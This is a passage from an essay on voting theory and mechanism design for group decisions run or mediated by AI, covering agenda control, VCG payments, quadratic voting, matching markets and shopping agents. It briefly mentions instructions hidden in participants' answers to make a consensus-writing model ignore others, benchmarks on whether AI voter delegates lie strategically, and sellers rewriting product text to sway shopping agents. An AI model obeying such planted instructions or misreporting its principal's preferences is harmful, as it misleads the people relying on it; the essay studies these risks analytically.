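This is much harder in practice than it sounds. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, and that voters must choose honestly in each vote, even between plans they find nearly identical. The agenda setter may also need many votes. In two dimensions, let *r* be the radius of the smallest circle that touches every line of the kind Plott described. One vote can move the policy at most 2*r* further from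 the circle's centre. If *r* is 1 and the current policy is 2 from the centre, reaching a policy 30 from the centre takes at least 14 votes, with proposals that swing widely from one side to the other. Moving closer to the centre never takes more than two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small in most electorates, so majority voting should usually keep policy near the middle.

Software weakens some of these limits. A system that has interviewed everyone has a record of their preferences, and AI delegates could get through 14 votes in seconds. The system could also wait for the result of each vote before writing the next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much power this gives an agenda setter, even when voters look ahead. In the paper's example, Z is the current policy, there are three rounds of voting,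 and only the agenda setter can make proposals.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The setter proposes Y, then X, then W. All three proposals pass, although every voter prefers Z to W. If the voters rejected Y in the first round, the setter would still have two rounds, enough to get Y and then X through. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between W and X, and voters 1 and 3 prefer W. They face the same choice in the other two rounds.

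Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of voting, an agenda setter always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition holds when a group is dividing money, and almost always when policies differ in three or more respects. A setter can create it by combining unrelated issues into one package, which an AI that composes policies could do easily.

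Procedural rules can restrain the agenda setter. If she had to publish the whole sequence of votes in advance, the best she could get in this example would be X. If the last vote always had to be against the original policy, Z, then W would lose by three votes to none, and only Y could replace Z. British and American parliamentary procedure normally has a rule of this kind, but she could get round it if she had time to introduce another bill. The results also assume that the setter wants a particular policy and that nobody else can make proposals. If software picks proposals to maximise some score, such as how much people use the service, that score takes the place of the setter's preferences. Letting residents add proposals would remove the setter's monopoly.

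### Ways to decide anyway

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if each member chooses consistently between gambles, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The proof doesn't supply the weights, so the two voters would still be arguing about *w*. Harsanyi suggested imagining what someone would choose if she were equally likely to be anyone in the group, but she would have to compare their lives herself. Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected to requiring the group to treat gambles as a person does. If Ana and Ben both need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ana, yet a sum with equal weights counts both options as equally good.

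Bargaining theory avoids comparing people's scales. John Nash's 1950 solution multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement, and picks the outcome with the highest product. Changing someone's scale multiplies every product by the same number, so the winner stays the same. But the result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the two voters would otherwise each get 0 on their original scales, and lotteries are allowed, Nash's solution gives A a 4/9 chance and B a 5/9 chance. If they would otherwise be left with C, it picks B for certain, because voter 2 is already nearly satisfied with C. If they would be left with A, they keep A. The method therefore assumes that the outcome without an agreement is fair, and it favours people who would do well without one.

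Groups can sometimes avoid having a single winner by electing several representatives, publishing a slate of statements, dividing a budget in proportion to support, or using a lottery. Liu and colleagues show that when no answer beats all the others, a language model trained to win pairwise comparisons should vary its answers, which gives minority views a chance to appear. Proportional methods assume that people can share or take turns, and that the group accepts some measure of how much each person is due. A proportional method could give each of the three people a third of the 100 euros, but two of them would still have the votes to take the other's share.

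Deliberation might keep majority votes from going in circles even if it doesn't make people agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm but would take hot over cold. They disagree about the best temperature, but each likes the porridge less the further it gets from their own ideal, so majority voting picks warm. Several theorists have argued that discussion can help people see an issue along a single dimension, like temperature, and a 2013 study by Christian List and others found that it sometimes does. The Habermas Machine's trials measured whether people took the same side, so they can't show whether AI mediation has this effect. Whoever frames the discussion also influences which dimension people use, and so who ends up in the middle. Deliberation is less likely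 to help when people care only about their own share, because dividing money between three people doesn't reduce to one dimension.

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting a society to have consistent preferences as a person does. If it needn't, people could concentrate on fitting their plans together, as they do in a market, where one buys bread, another buys rice and nobody ranks the results for the group. This works well for things that people can have separately, including many of Schneier's examples. For a law that binds everyone, Arrow had a good reply. Without a consistent group ranking, the result can depend on the order in which the group considers its options.

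## Truthful reporting and payments in tailor-made group decisions

Every rule for combining preferences relies on what people report, and the seventh premise is that they have reason to report truthfully. Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cleo, share an empty plot of land. They can build a playground, plant a garden, or adopt an AI's mixed design, with swings at one end and vegetable beds at the other. The table shows what each option is really worth to each neighbour, in euros.

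| | Playground | Garden | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Ben | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Cleo | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| **Total** | 80 | 80 | **120** |

If the AI collects these figures and picks the highest total, the mix wins. But Ana prefers the playground, and she can get it by claiming it is worth 200 to her. She gains 15, but the three of them together lose 40. A cap on her total claims doesn't help much. Her true figures add up to 105, and if she puts all 105 on the playground, it still wins, with 125 against 80 for the garden.

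Any detail that can change the outcome gives someone a reason to lie about it. If Ana could tick only one option, she could lie only by ticking a different one. Scores let her exaggerate how much she likes one option and understate how much she likes another, by exactly as much as she needs.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voting rules can't avoid this problem. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for every rule that has at least three options, uses no chance, lets each option win in some election and has no dictator. Under any such rule, a voter in some election can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which people send scores or essays instead of rankings, so letting people say more doesn't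 remove the problem.

A group can still get honest reports by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. Drawing one voter's ballot at random works, because nobody gains by naming anything but her favourite. Restricting the question also works. If the neighbours were choosing only the height of a fence, they could adopt the middle of their three answers, and someone who wants a higher fence would gain nothing by exaggerating. Designs composed by an AI usually differ in too many ways for the second method to work, and the remaining option is to use money.

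### How much a lie is worth

The theorem doesn't say how much a liar can gain. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, measure this by asking how many extra honest voters with the same preferences would do a voter as much good as her best lie. Their example, with 13 voters, looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
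| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

D wins under both the Borda count and instant runoff, the worst result for the first voter. If she ranks the options C, A, B, D instead, C wins under both rules. Two more honest voters who agreed with her would also have made C win under Borda, but instant runoff might take twelve such voters, enough to give her side a majority.

In the worst case, with *n* voters and *m* options, one voter's lie is worth *n* − 1 honest votes under instant runoff and about half of *n* under plurality. Under Borda it is worth *m* − 2, however many people vote. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can keep this below *m* − 2 for every number of voters. With four options, that is only two honest votes, but if an AI drafts 1,000 options, one lie can be worth 998.

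To gain by lying, a voter also has to find a lie that works. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 neural networks trained to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for them to manipulate, and instant runoff was hard. So Borda limits how much a voter can gain by lying but may make it easier to find a lie that works. Under many rules, a voter must know a large share of the other votes to be sure that her lie won't backfire. The organisers would therefore have to keep any interview records away from AI delegates.

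### Charging people for changing the result

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a way to make honesty pay, now called the VCG mechanism. It picks the option *x\** with the highest reported total. Each person *i* then pays an amount that Dütting and colleagues give, in their work on simple auction forms, as

*pᵢ* = max over *x* of Σ *vⱼ(x)* − Σ *vⱼ(x\*)*,

where *vⱼ(x)* is the value that person *j* reports for option *x*, and both sums leave out *i*. The first sum is the most the others could have had if *i* had stayed away, and the second is what they get now. The payment is therefore the loss that *i* causes them.

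Without Ana, Ben and Cleo would choose the garden, which is worth 80 to them together. The mix is worth 75 to them, so Ana pays the difference of 5. Ben and Cleo each pay nothing, because if either were absent, no option would be worth more to the remaining two than the mix. Ana ends up with 45 − 5 = 40.

Now suppose she claims the playground is worth 200. She gets it, but Ben and Cleo are left with 20 instead of 80, so she pays 60. The playground is actually worth 60 to her, so her net gain is 0 instead of 40.

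This works whatever the others report. Ana ends up with her own value for the chosen option plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount she can't influence. She therefore wants the option with the highest total, and if she reports honestly, the mechanism will choose it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to VCG because VCG doesn't allow for every possible preference. It assumes that everyone cares about money and that having more or less of it doesn't change how many euros the plot is worth to them.

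### When reports shape the options

The proof requires the mechanism to pick the best option from a range that Ana's report can't alter, and to use correct values. A printed list meets both conditions automatically, but an AI that writes options and predicts values can violate both.

Suppose Ana tells the AI, before it drafts anything, that most of the soil is contaminated. The AI drops the garden and the mix, and designs a playground with a few flower boxes, which is worth 58 to Ana, 15 to Ben and 30 to Cleo. Everyone then reports these values honestly. The new design wins with a total value of 103, against 80 for the playground, and Ana pays nothing because no other option on the list would suit Ben and Cleo better. She gets 58 instead of 40, while the total falls from 120 to 103. The payments don't deter her because they are calculated by comparing the result only with other options on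 the list, and she has removed the ones that would have cost her money.

The neighbours could test the soil, but they would find it harder to check a claim about her taste, such as a claim that she would never set foot in a garden. That claim could have the same effect if it led the AI to stop drafting gardens.

One repair is to set the range of possible outcomes before people report their values. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call a rule "maximal in its range" if it always picks the outcome with the highest total value from a fixed set, even if better outcomes exist outside the set. They prove that VCG payments keep such a rule truthful. A council could have an AI write a hundred designs from a public brief before asking residents what each is worth to them. To fit the designs to local wishes, the council could first interview a random sample of residents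 and leave them out of the valuation. But those residents would still live beside the plot, so they would have a reason to slant their answers.

The drawback is that the group can't add a better design when people's answers point to one. Nisan and Ronen show, for example, that when an auctioneer selling many items uses VCG payments but can't always find the best allocation, bidders have reason to be truthful only if the auction sometimes withholds an item from the only person who wants it.

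Fixing the range doesn't ensure honest reports if the software can't find the best option in it. Nisan and Ronen imagine an auction whose software gives a single item to the second-highest bidder, at the price of the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million, so Alice would do better to bid just below him. Then Bob would want to bid below her, and so on. An AI searching billions of possible bus timetables would make less absurd mistakes, but someone could still gain from them by reporting falsely.

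Nisan and Ronen's partial remedy is a "second chance". Besides her honest values, each participant can submit an appeal, an alternative set of values for the software to try. The mechanism keeps the result with the highest total value, measured by the values people originally reported. The only reason to lie in a mechanism of this kind is to help the software find a better outcome, and an appeal lets people do that without lying. This gives participants a strong reason to be honest but doesn't guarantee honesty, because its effect depends on what they know about the software.

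### When a model predicts the values

A small error in the predicted values leaves only a small reward for lying, under the right conditions. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study households that shift their electricity use to help the grid. Households find it hard to put a price on running the washing machine at night, so the system asks each of them to compare *K* pairs of options, estimates their costs from the answers, and applies VCG. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, nobody can gain more than *ε* by lying, where, ignoring logarithmic factors in *K*, *ε* shrinks in proportion to

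*d*√(log(1/*δ*)/*K*)

and *d* is the number of features that determine a household's costs. To halve the possible gain from lying, the system has to ask four times as many questions. An honest household can also end up as much as *ε* worse off than if it had not taken part. The proof assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features, and that people's answers follow a standard model of slightly random choice.

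Landolt and colleagues estimate each household's costs only from its own answers. A language model that reads everyone's answers together might let one person's answers affect its estimate of another's values. Suppose it infers from Ana's description that families on this street dislike gardening, and lowers its estimate of the garden's value to Ben from 50 to 40. The garden is then worth 70 to Ben and Cleo together, less than the mix is worth to them, and Ana's payment falls from 5 to nothing. To prevent this, the organisers could predict Ben's values only from what Ben says and from data collected beforehand. They would also have to guard against instructions to the model hidden in a participant's answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists examples meant to make a consensus-writing model ignore everyone else's opinions.

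*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) makes this separation a general principle for experts paid for written advice. An expert's report may influence the decision, but it must not influence the standard that determines her pay. Let *ε* now measure how far her report can shift that standard, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *L* measure how sensitive her pay is to such shifts. Her incentive to be honest then falls by at most 2*Lε*. If honesty would otherwise earn her 10 more than lying, *L* is 20 and *ε* is 0.1, she keeps an advantage of at least 6, which is enough unless she has 6 or more at stake in the decision. The paper covers advice rather than preferences, but Ana's case is similar because her payment depends on an estimate of Ben's values that she can influence.

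An AI delegate may not have a single true value to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if an agent's values change with its prompt, then for any payment scheme, some choice of prompts makes honest reporting a losing strategy. For example, a delegate might value the mix at 45 when asked what Ana would pay for it, but at 30 when asked what she would accept to give it up. Ana might have the same problem if she partly constructs her preferences as she answers.

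### Surplus, collusion and wealth

Even with a fixed list and perfect values, the neighbours have to do something with Ana's 5 euros. If they split the money between Ben and Cleo, Ben can claim that the garden is worth 85 to him. The mix still wins, by 120 to 115, but Ana now pays 40, and Ben's share rises from 2.50 to 20. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no payment scheme can always choose the best option, make honesty everyone's best strategy and return all the money to the group. So the neighbours would have to give the surplus to someone outside the group. In a large town, few people change the result, so most would pay nothing but would also have little reason to describe their wishes carefully.

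VCG protects against a single liar but not against two who cooperate. Suppose Ana and Cleo each claim that the playground is worth 200. It wins, and neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough. Ana gets 60 instead of 40, and Cleo gets 20 instead of 35. If Ana gives Cleo 17 euros, both are better off, while Ben loses the 40 euros of value he would have had. AI delegates could make such deals much easier to arrange, and someone who registered two delegates could do the same alone.

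VCG also measures value by what people are willing to pay, which usually rises with wealth. Suppose Ben's feelings about the plot stay the same, but he becomes rich enough to pay six times as much for everything he wants. The garden is now worth 300 euros to him and the mix 240. The garden beats the mix by 330 to 320 in total, and he pays 50 for it, which is now a small sum to him. I think this dependence on wealth is a stronger objection to using VCG for laws than any of its technical problems. It matters much less when neighbours with similar incomes are deciding about a shared drain.

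### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives everyone the same budget of credits. Casting *n* votes on a question costs *n²* credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. If every vote has the same small chance of changing the result, someone who cares twice as much about a question buys about twice as many votes.

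In the earlier election, 51 voters slightly preferred A, by 0.02, and 49 strongly preferred B, by 1. Each of B's supporters would buy about fifty times as many votes as each of A's, so B would win, which is the result with the higher total utility. The economist Glen Weyl, who popularised the method, and the statistician Steven Lalley proved that a version using real money approaches the best result in large electorates, under certain assumptions about voters. Using credits instead removes the advantage of wealth, but credits are only useful for voting on other questions, so a voter who is sure that her side will win one question does better to save her credits for another. Equal budgets also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, as does rescaling everyone's utilities to the same total.

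Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to false identities. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but if she splits the credits among 100 accounts, she can buy 100 votes.

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills, with 100 credits each. This shows that busy politicians can use it, but not that they chose better bills than they would have with ordinary votes. A 2021 online experiment by Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues is more informative. When participants had enough credits, their quadratic votes on social causes matched their donations more closely than their answers on an ordinary rating scale did. Neither case involved an AI that keeps adding options, and 100 credits divided among a thousand drafts would leave very little for each.

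### Personal prices for shared goods

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people different prices for the same shared good, so that everyone would want the same amount of it. Suppose the neighbours are planting a hedge that costs 30 euros a metre. The first bit of hedge is worth 20 euros a metre to Ana, 15 to Ben and 10 to Cleo, and for each of them the value falls by 1 euro with every metre planted. If Ana pays 15 euros a metre, Ben 10 and Cleo 5, the prices cover the cost and all three want exactly 5 metres. That length also maximises the hedge's total value minus its cost.

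It is difficult to find out what the hedge is worth to each person because, as in Samuelson's point about the shared drain, people can gain by understating it. If Ben claims that the first bit of hedge is worth only 9 euros a metre to him, the same method gives a 3-metre hedge and charges him 6 euros a metre. His net benefit rises from 12.50 to 22.50 euros, while the others get a shorter hedge at a higher price.

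People may be more honest than this suggests. In an experiment that the economist Peter Bohm published in 1972, groups of people in Stockholm said how much they would pay to see a new television programme. Some groups would have to pay what they said, others a flat fee or nothing, yet the groups' answers didn't differ significantly. A television programme costs little, though, and people might behave differently over a tax bill.

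An AI might make personal prices more practical by predicting people's values from facts that are hard to fake, such as how far they live from the plot. Ben would then gain nothing by lying about the hedge. But if his neighbours like hedges, he could end up paying for one he doesn't want. If he could appeal, he would again have a reason to lie.

### Auctions for a model's words

Research on combining several parties' wishes in a language model's output has mostly dealt with advertisers, because they can pay. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes auctions in which advertisers bid on a text as a model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid. In one version, the auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids. If an airline's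 model gives "fly" a probability of 80%, a hotel's model gives it 20%, and they bid 3 and 1, the next word is "fly" with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%. A higher bid always moves the text towards what that advertiser's model would write. This lets the auctioneer charge a second-price-style payment based on the lowest bid that would have changed the word.

The auction assumes that advertisers submit their real models. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) object in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that advertisers can easily manipulate the auction by submitting other models. They also point out that an advertiser could pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the bidding for the word that names the airline.

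Their own auction, MOSAIC, works with whole replies. A model writes a set of candidates, and each advertiser reports how much each one is worth to it. The auction then picks a reply by lottery, favoring replies that have higher total value and are more natural, meaning that an ordinary model would be more likely to write them. If two replies are equally natural, their totals are 2 and 1, and the setting that controls randomness is 1, the reply with the higher total has a 73% chance. With the right payments, honest reporting is each advertiser's best strategy for any fixed set of candidates, even a poor one. This is because the lottery exactly maximizes a combination of value, naturalness and variety over those candidates. MOSAIC is therefore related to the maximal-in-range rules, but it chooses among lotteries instead of single outcomes.

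Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions in 1,250 runs, each with two simulated advertisers. Four candidates written by a model that had read descriptions of the advertisers gave a result closer to the theoretical optimum than 20 candidates written without the descriptions. But the advertisers supply those descriptions, so they can influence which candidates the model writes. The researchers say that descriptions should be accurate and easy to check, but the payments don't enforce this, which is the same weakness Ana exploited with her story about the soil.

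The method could also combine residents' wishes for a policy text, if they were willing to pay. But a resident who doesn't participate still has to live with the policy, and Soumalias and colleagues found they could not guarantee that everyone would gain from participating.

### Whether AI voters lie

If delegates report on people's behalf, the outcome depends on whether the delegates are honest. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would test this under five voting rules. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, and a lie would help the AI voter in exactly half of them. The AI sees everyone else's ballot, and a program checks every ballot the AI could cast. Some prompts ask for a sincere vote, some ask for the best possible result, and some stress the importance of honest voting.

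The paper reports results only for simple comparison strategies, not yet for language models. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random improves her result in 22% of the elections where a lie can help, so a model would have to do much better than that to show any skill at manipulation. In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), AI voters vote again after seeing the first-round totals. But in elections for individual candidates, the prompt includes a discussion of wasted votes, permission to vote strategically and the names of the likely winners, so a model that switches its vote may simply be following the prompt's suggestion.

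In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in a VCG-style auction, where honest bidding is always the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid its exact value in only one. The auction still produced an efficient result every time, so the second model's errors did no harm there.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested rules that match people to jobs or school places. AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human participants had in comparable experiments. However, they weren't always more honest under a rule that makes honesty the best strategy than under one that doesn't. Their honesty may come partly from their training or the prompt, rather than from working out which strategy is best. Such honesty helps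 under ordinary voting rules, where a more calculating delegate would look for a lie that benefits its owner, but it would disappear if owners told their delegates to win. Organisers could test each model before admitting it as a delegate, but they would also have to check or write its instructions.

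## Made-to-order goods and matches in markets

Honest and detailed reports of what people want are of little use if nobody can supply it. The eighth premise is that producers and governments can do so for very large numbers of people. This is easiest to test in markets, because each buyer can have something different.

Product menus are short because sellers have to pay to learn what a buyer wants, design a version that suits her, and make it. Language models have already cut the first cost, since they can read a paragraph about what a buyer wants. How much longer menus can get depends on the other two. In the earlier restaurant model, the best menu had 5 dishes when adding a dish cost 1. If AI made design free, the best menu would grow to 16 dishes if design had been nine-tenths of that cost, but would stay at 5 if it had been one-tenth.

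### From a family's app to a dog's vaccine

Software gains most from cheap design, because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy and run. In 2020 the writer Robin Sloan spent a week building a messaging app for his family of four, and half of that time went to code-signing. In *Software for One*, Waxman (2026) recalls Sloan's app and describes several that he built for his own household in six months with the help of AI. One began as a sleep consultant's PDF of rules for when a baby's nap fails. Waxman spent a week of evenings turning it into a schedule, shared with his wife and their nanny, that re-plans the day when a nap runs short.

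Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, tells a similar story about a swimming log. The developers were withdrawing his old app, which had never recorded his gym workouts. He found no other app that could turn typed notes into data, so he built his own with Claude.

Both men are enthusiasts who don't mind spending their evenings on this, and neither had to support other users. Dynamic Business' *From solo AI build to App Store launch* describes an app that had to become a product. Isabella Young had never written software before she built a parenting app with Claude. She eventually hit problems that AI couldn't solve and handed the rebuild to a professional studio. A company's app has to work for strangers, whereas a parent who finds a mistake in his own nap schedule can fix it the same evening.

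For physical goods, production is often still the obstacle. Fortune (2026) reports that Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, used ChatGPT to plan how to treat his dog Rosie's cancer. He also used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, to look for mutated proteins that a treatment could target. But he couldn't sequence Rosie's DNA or make a vaccine at home. According to Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026), a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales did the sequencing. The university's RNA Institute then produced the vaccine in just under two months. AI helped an outsider with the design, but few pet owners could get two specialist laboratories to work on one dog. Schneier's made-to-order dinner has the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone still has to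 cook each plate.

### Markets that were impractical before

AI can also better match people with existing goods, jobs and each other. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will greatly reduce transaction costs (the costs of using a market, such as searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts). Lower costs could allow some market designs that have rarely been practical.

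Their main example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job applicant applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. This repeats until every applicant still without a job has run out of employers to apply to. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to the matches they got. Applicants also gain nothing by lying about their rankings.

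The procedure needs complete rankings, which nobody can produce for thousands of jobs. Most matching platforms therefore recommend much the same "best" options to everyone. A model could instead fill in each ranking from a written description, as in the Prolific experiment. The guarantees would then apply to the model's rankings, so an applicant it misunderstood could end up in a stable match she dislikes.

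Shahidi and colleagues also suggest using agents to ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question suggests that she plans to have a child. If every applicant's agent had to ask every question the law allows, asking would reveal nothing about her.

They expect the number of things people care about to be a key predictor of where people will use agents. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to natural light. An agent can save the buyer more work, but it can also misunderstand her in more ways.

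Cheap agents also create new frictions. Applicants can overwhelm employers by sending a tailored letter to every one of them. Sellers can make prices harder to compare, or use what an agent reveals to charge its owner more. Who owns the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors and may program to steer them. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, expects people to eventually have their own agents, but warns that platforms could keep their power by restricting which agents can communicate with each other.

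### When a platform can choose for people

A platform can let people search for partners or match them itself. *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Shi, 2023) compares how much communication each approach needs to reach a good outcome, in which no customer and provider could both gain much by switching to each other. Which approach needs less depends on how well a standard questionnaire captures each side's preferences.

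Let *d_I* be the smallest chance, across all possible pairs, that a customer values a provider about as highly as their descriptions allow. Let *d_J* be the smallest chance that serving her costs him about as little as the descriptions allow. A high value means that preferences are easy to describe. A recommendation that looks good on paper then suits both sides with a probability of at least *d_I* × *d_J*. With *n* people on each side, and providers who fall into large enough groups with similar descriptions, central matching almost always succeeds if the platform gives each customer an average of

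3 ln *n* / (*d_I* × *d_J*)

recommendations. For 1,000 customers and 1,000 providers, that is 26 recommendations if both values are 0.9, and 83 if both are 0.5. If both are 0.1, the formula gives 2,072, which is more than the number of providers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Customers who search already know their own tastes, so the number of providers they need to contact depends on *d_J*, not *d_I*. Customer search suits Airbnb, where most hosts want only a reliable guest on a free date but guests can be very particular. When customers' needs are easy to describe but providers are choosy, as in data entry, Shi recommends that providers search. Families and nannies are both choosy, so both should search. For furniture assembly, where both sides' preferences are simple, the platform can choose the match.

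Text should move this line, because people can write about wishes that no questionnaire covers. If it raised both values from 0.1 to 0.5, central matching would become practical in the example. Interviewing only one side thoroughly is not enough, because if only the customers' value rose, the formula would still give 414 recommendations and the platform would do better to let providers search.

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a 2026 essay, tests the idea in a simulated marketplace. Customers requested jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase, and each gave different weights to six provider attributes. Letting a language model read free text produced better matches than a standard form, and it helped central matching beat search when each contact took enough attention. Most of the improvement came from how the model read the text,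 and follow-up questions added little.

### Searching among clones

Some preferences may be too complicated for any description. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models a person looking for a partner, but it could equally describe a search for an employee or a therapist. A personality is a point in *k* dimensions, one for each attribute, such as punctuality or style of humour. The person searching is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere inside it, and the best match is whoever is nearest.

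An AI clone is a noisy copy of a person:

clone = true personality + error,

where the error on each attribute is random, with standard deviation *σ*. A platform compares the searcher's clone with the clones of *n* candidates and picks the closest. Alternatively, she can meet *m* random people and choose the nearest, without error.

Liang first proves that for any *k* and any *σ* above zero, some finite number of meetings gives a better match on average than a search over infinitely many clones. With unlimited candidates, the platform can find a clone identical to the searcher's, but errors in the two clones can hide a real difference between the people, so the people themselves are still some distance apart on average. The best match from *m* meetings gets arbitrarily close to the searcher as *m* grows. With one attribute and *σ* = 0.05, the person behind the identical clone is 0.056 away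 on average and the best of *m* people she meets is 1/(*m* + 1) away, so 17 meetings are enough to beat the platform.

The second, more surprising theorem is that when *k* is large enough, two meetings beat the platform, however many clones it can search. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly everyone is close to the edge, so candidates differ little in their distance from the searcher. The clones' errors also add up across attributes, so which clone appears closest depends increasingly on chance. In Liang's simulation of a platform with 10,000 clones and *σ*² = 0.05, two meetings did better once there were about 150 attributes.

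But two meetings don't help much either. In this model, with 150 attributes, a random stranger is 0.993 away on average and the nearer of two is 0.990 away. Even if a platform had perfect information about all 10,000 people, the closest match it could find would still be about 0.94 away, so hardly anyone finds a close match by any method.

The theorem also depends on the error on each attribute staying the same size as the number of attributes grows. The ball always has radius 1, so with 150 attributes, people typically differ from the searcher by only about 0.08 on each, while each clone is typically wrong by about 0.22. If a clone's total error stayed fixed and small, a large enough pool of clones would beat two meetings. Liang shows that for any given number of attributes, more accurate clones can bring the expected distance as close to zero as one likes. The theorem also matters less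 if a few traits decide whether people get on, or if some traits predict the rest. Liang cites studies of couples that suggest compatibility can't be simplified in this way. Matching buyers with washing machines is simpler because most buyers care about a handful of features.

Clones may also be unfair to people the AI has less data about. Suppose two groups have the same range of personalities, but one has shared more data and so has more accurate clones. With many candidates, the platform is more likely to pick someone from that group, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows. The platform could therefore almost never choose someone who keeps her life offline, even if she would be an excellent match.

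### When everyone has an agent

The simulation in Strange Loop Canon's essay also tested what happens when every customer has an AI agent that contacts providers. Providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. The total number of replies also fell, from 48 for every 100 original requests to 10 for the 500 requests that replaced them. The size of the collapse depends on how the simulation treats an overloaded inbox.

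Each agent has good reason to send one more message, because doing so requires almost nothing of the agent's owner and might get an answer. But each extra message makes everyone else wait longer. Adding money and an exchange, so that agents could show how strongly they wanted something, recovered most of the lost welfare. These results come from a simulation in an essay, so their direction is more credible than the percentages. Prices also work best for standard goods. A nanny can tell from a high bid that a family is keen, but not whether she will like working for them.

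*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found related problems in another simulated market. AI agents came close to the best possible total welfare only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer. In such a market, a craftsman who takes an hour to prepare a quote would lose to a bot that answers at once.

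Some businesses have started to charge for traffic from AI agents. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets their owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to a pollution tax, since it makes agents' owners pay for the costs their agents impose on others.

### What shopping agents choose

An agent that reaches the right shop can still choose badly. The experiment in which Claude favoured one brand of fitness watch is from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings and labels, and asked three models from 2025 to buy something suitable for a typical person.

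All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. When one product was identical to the rest except for a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the position bias remained when they read a plain list instead of a web page.

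Sellers can take advantage of these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, a single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share, in one case by 24 percentage points.

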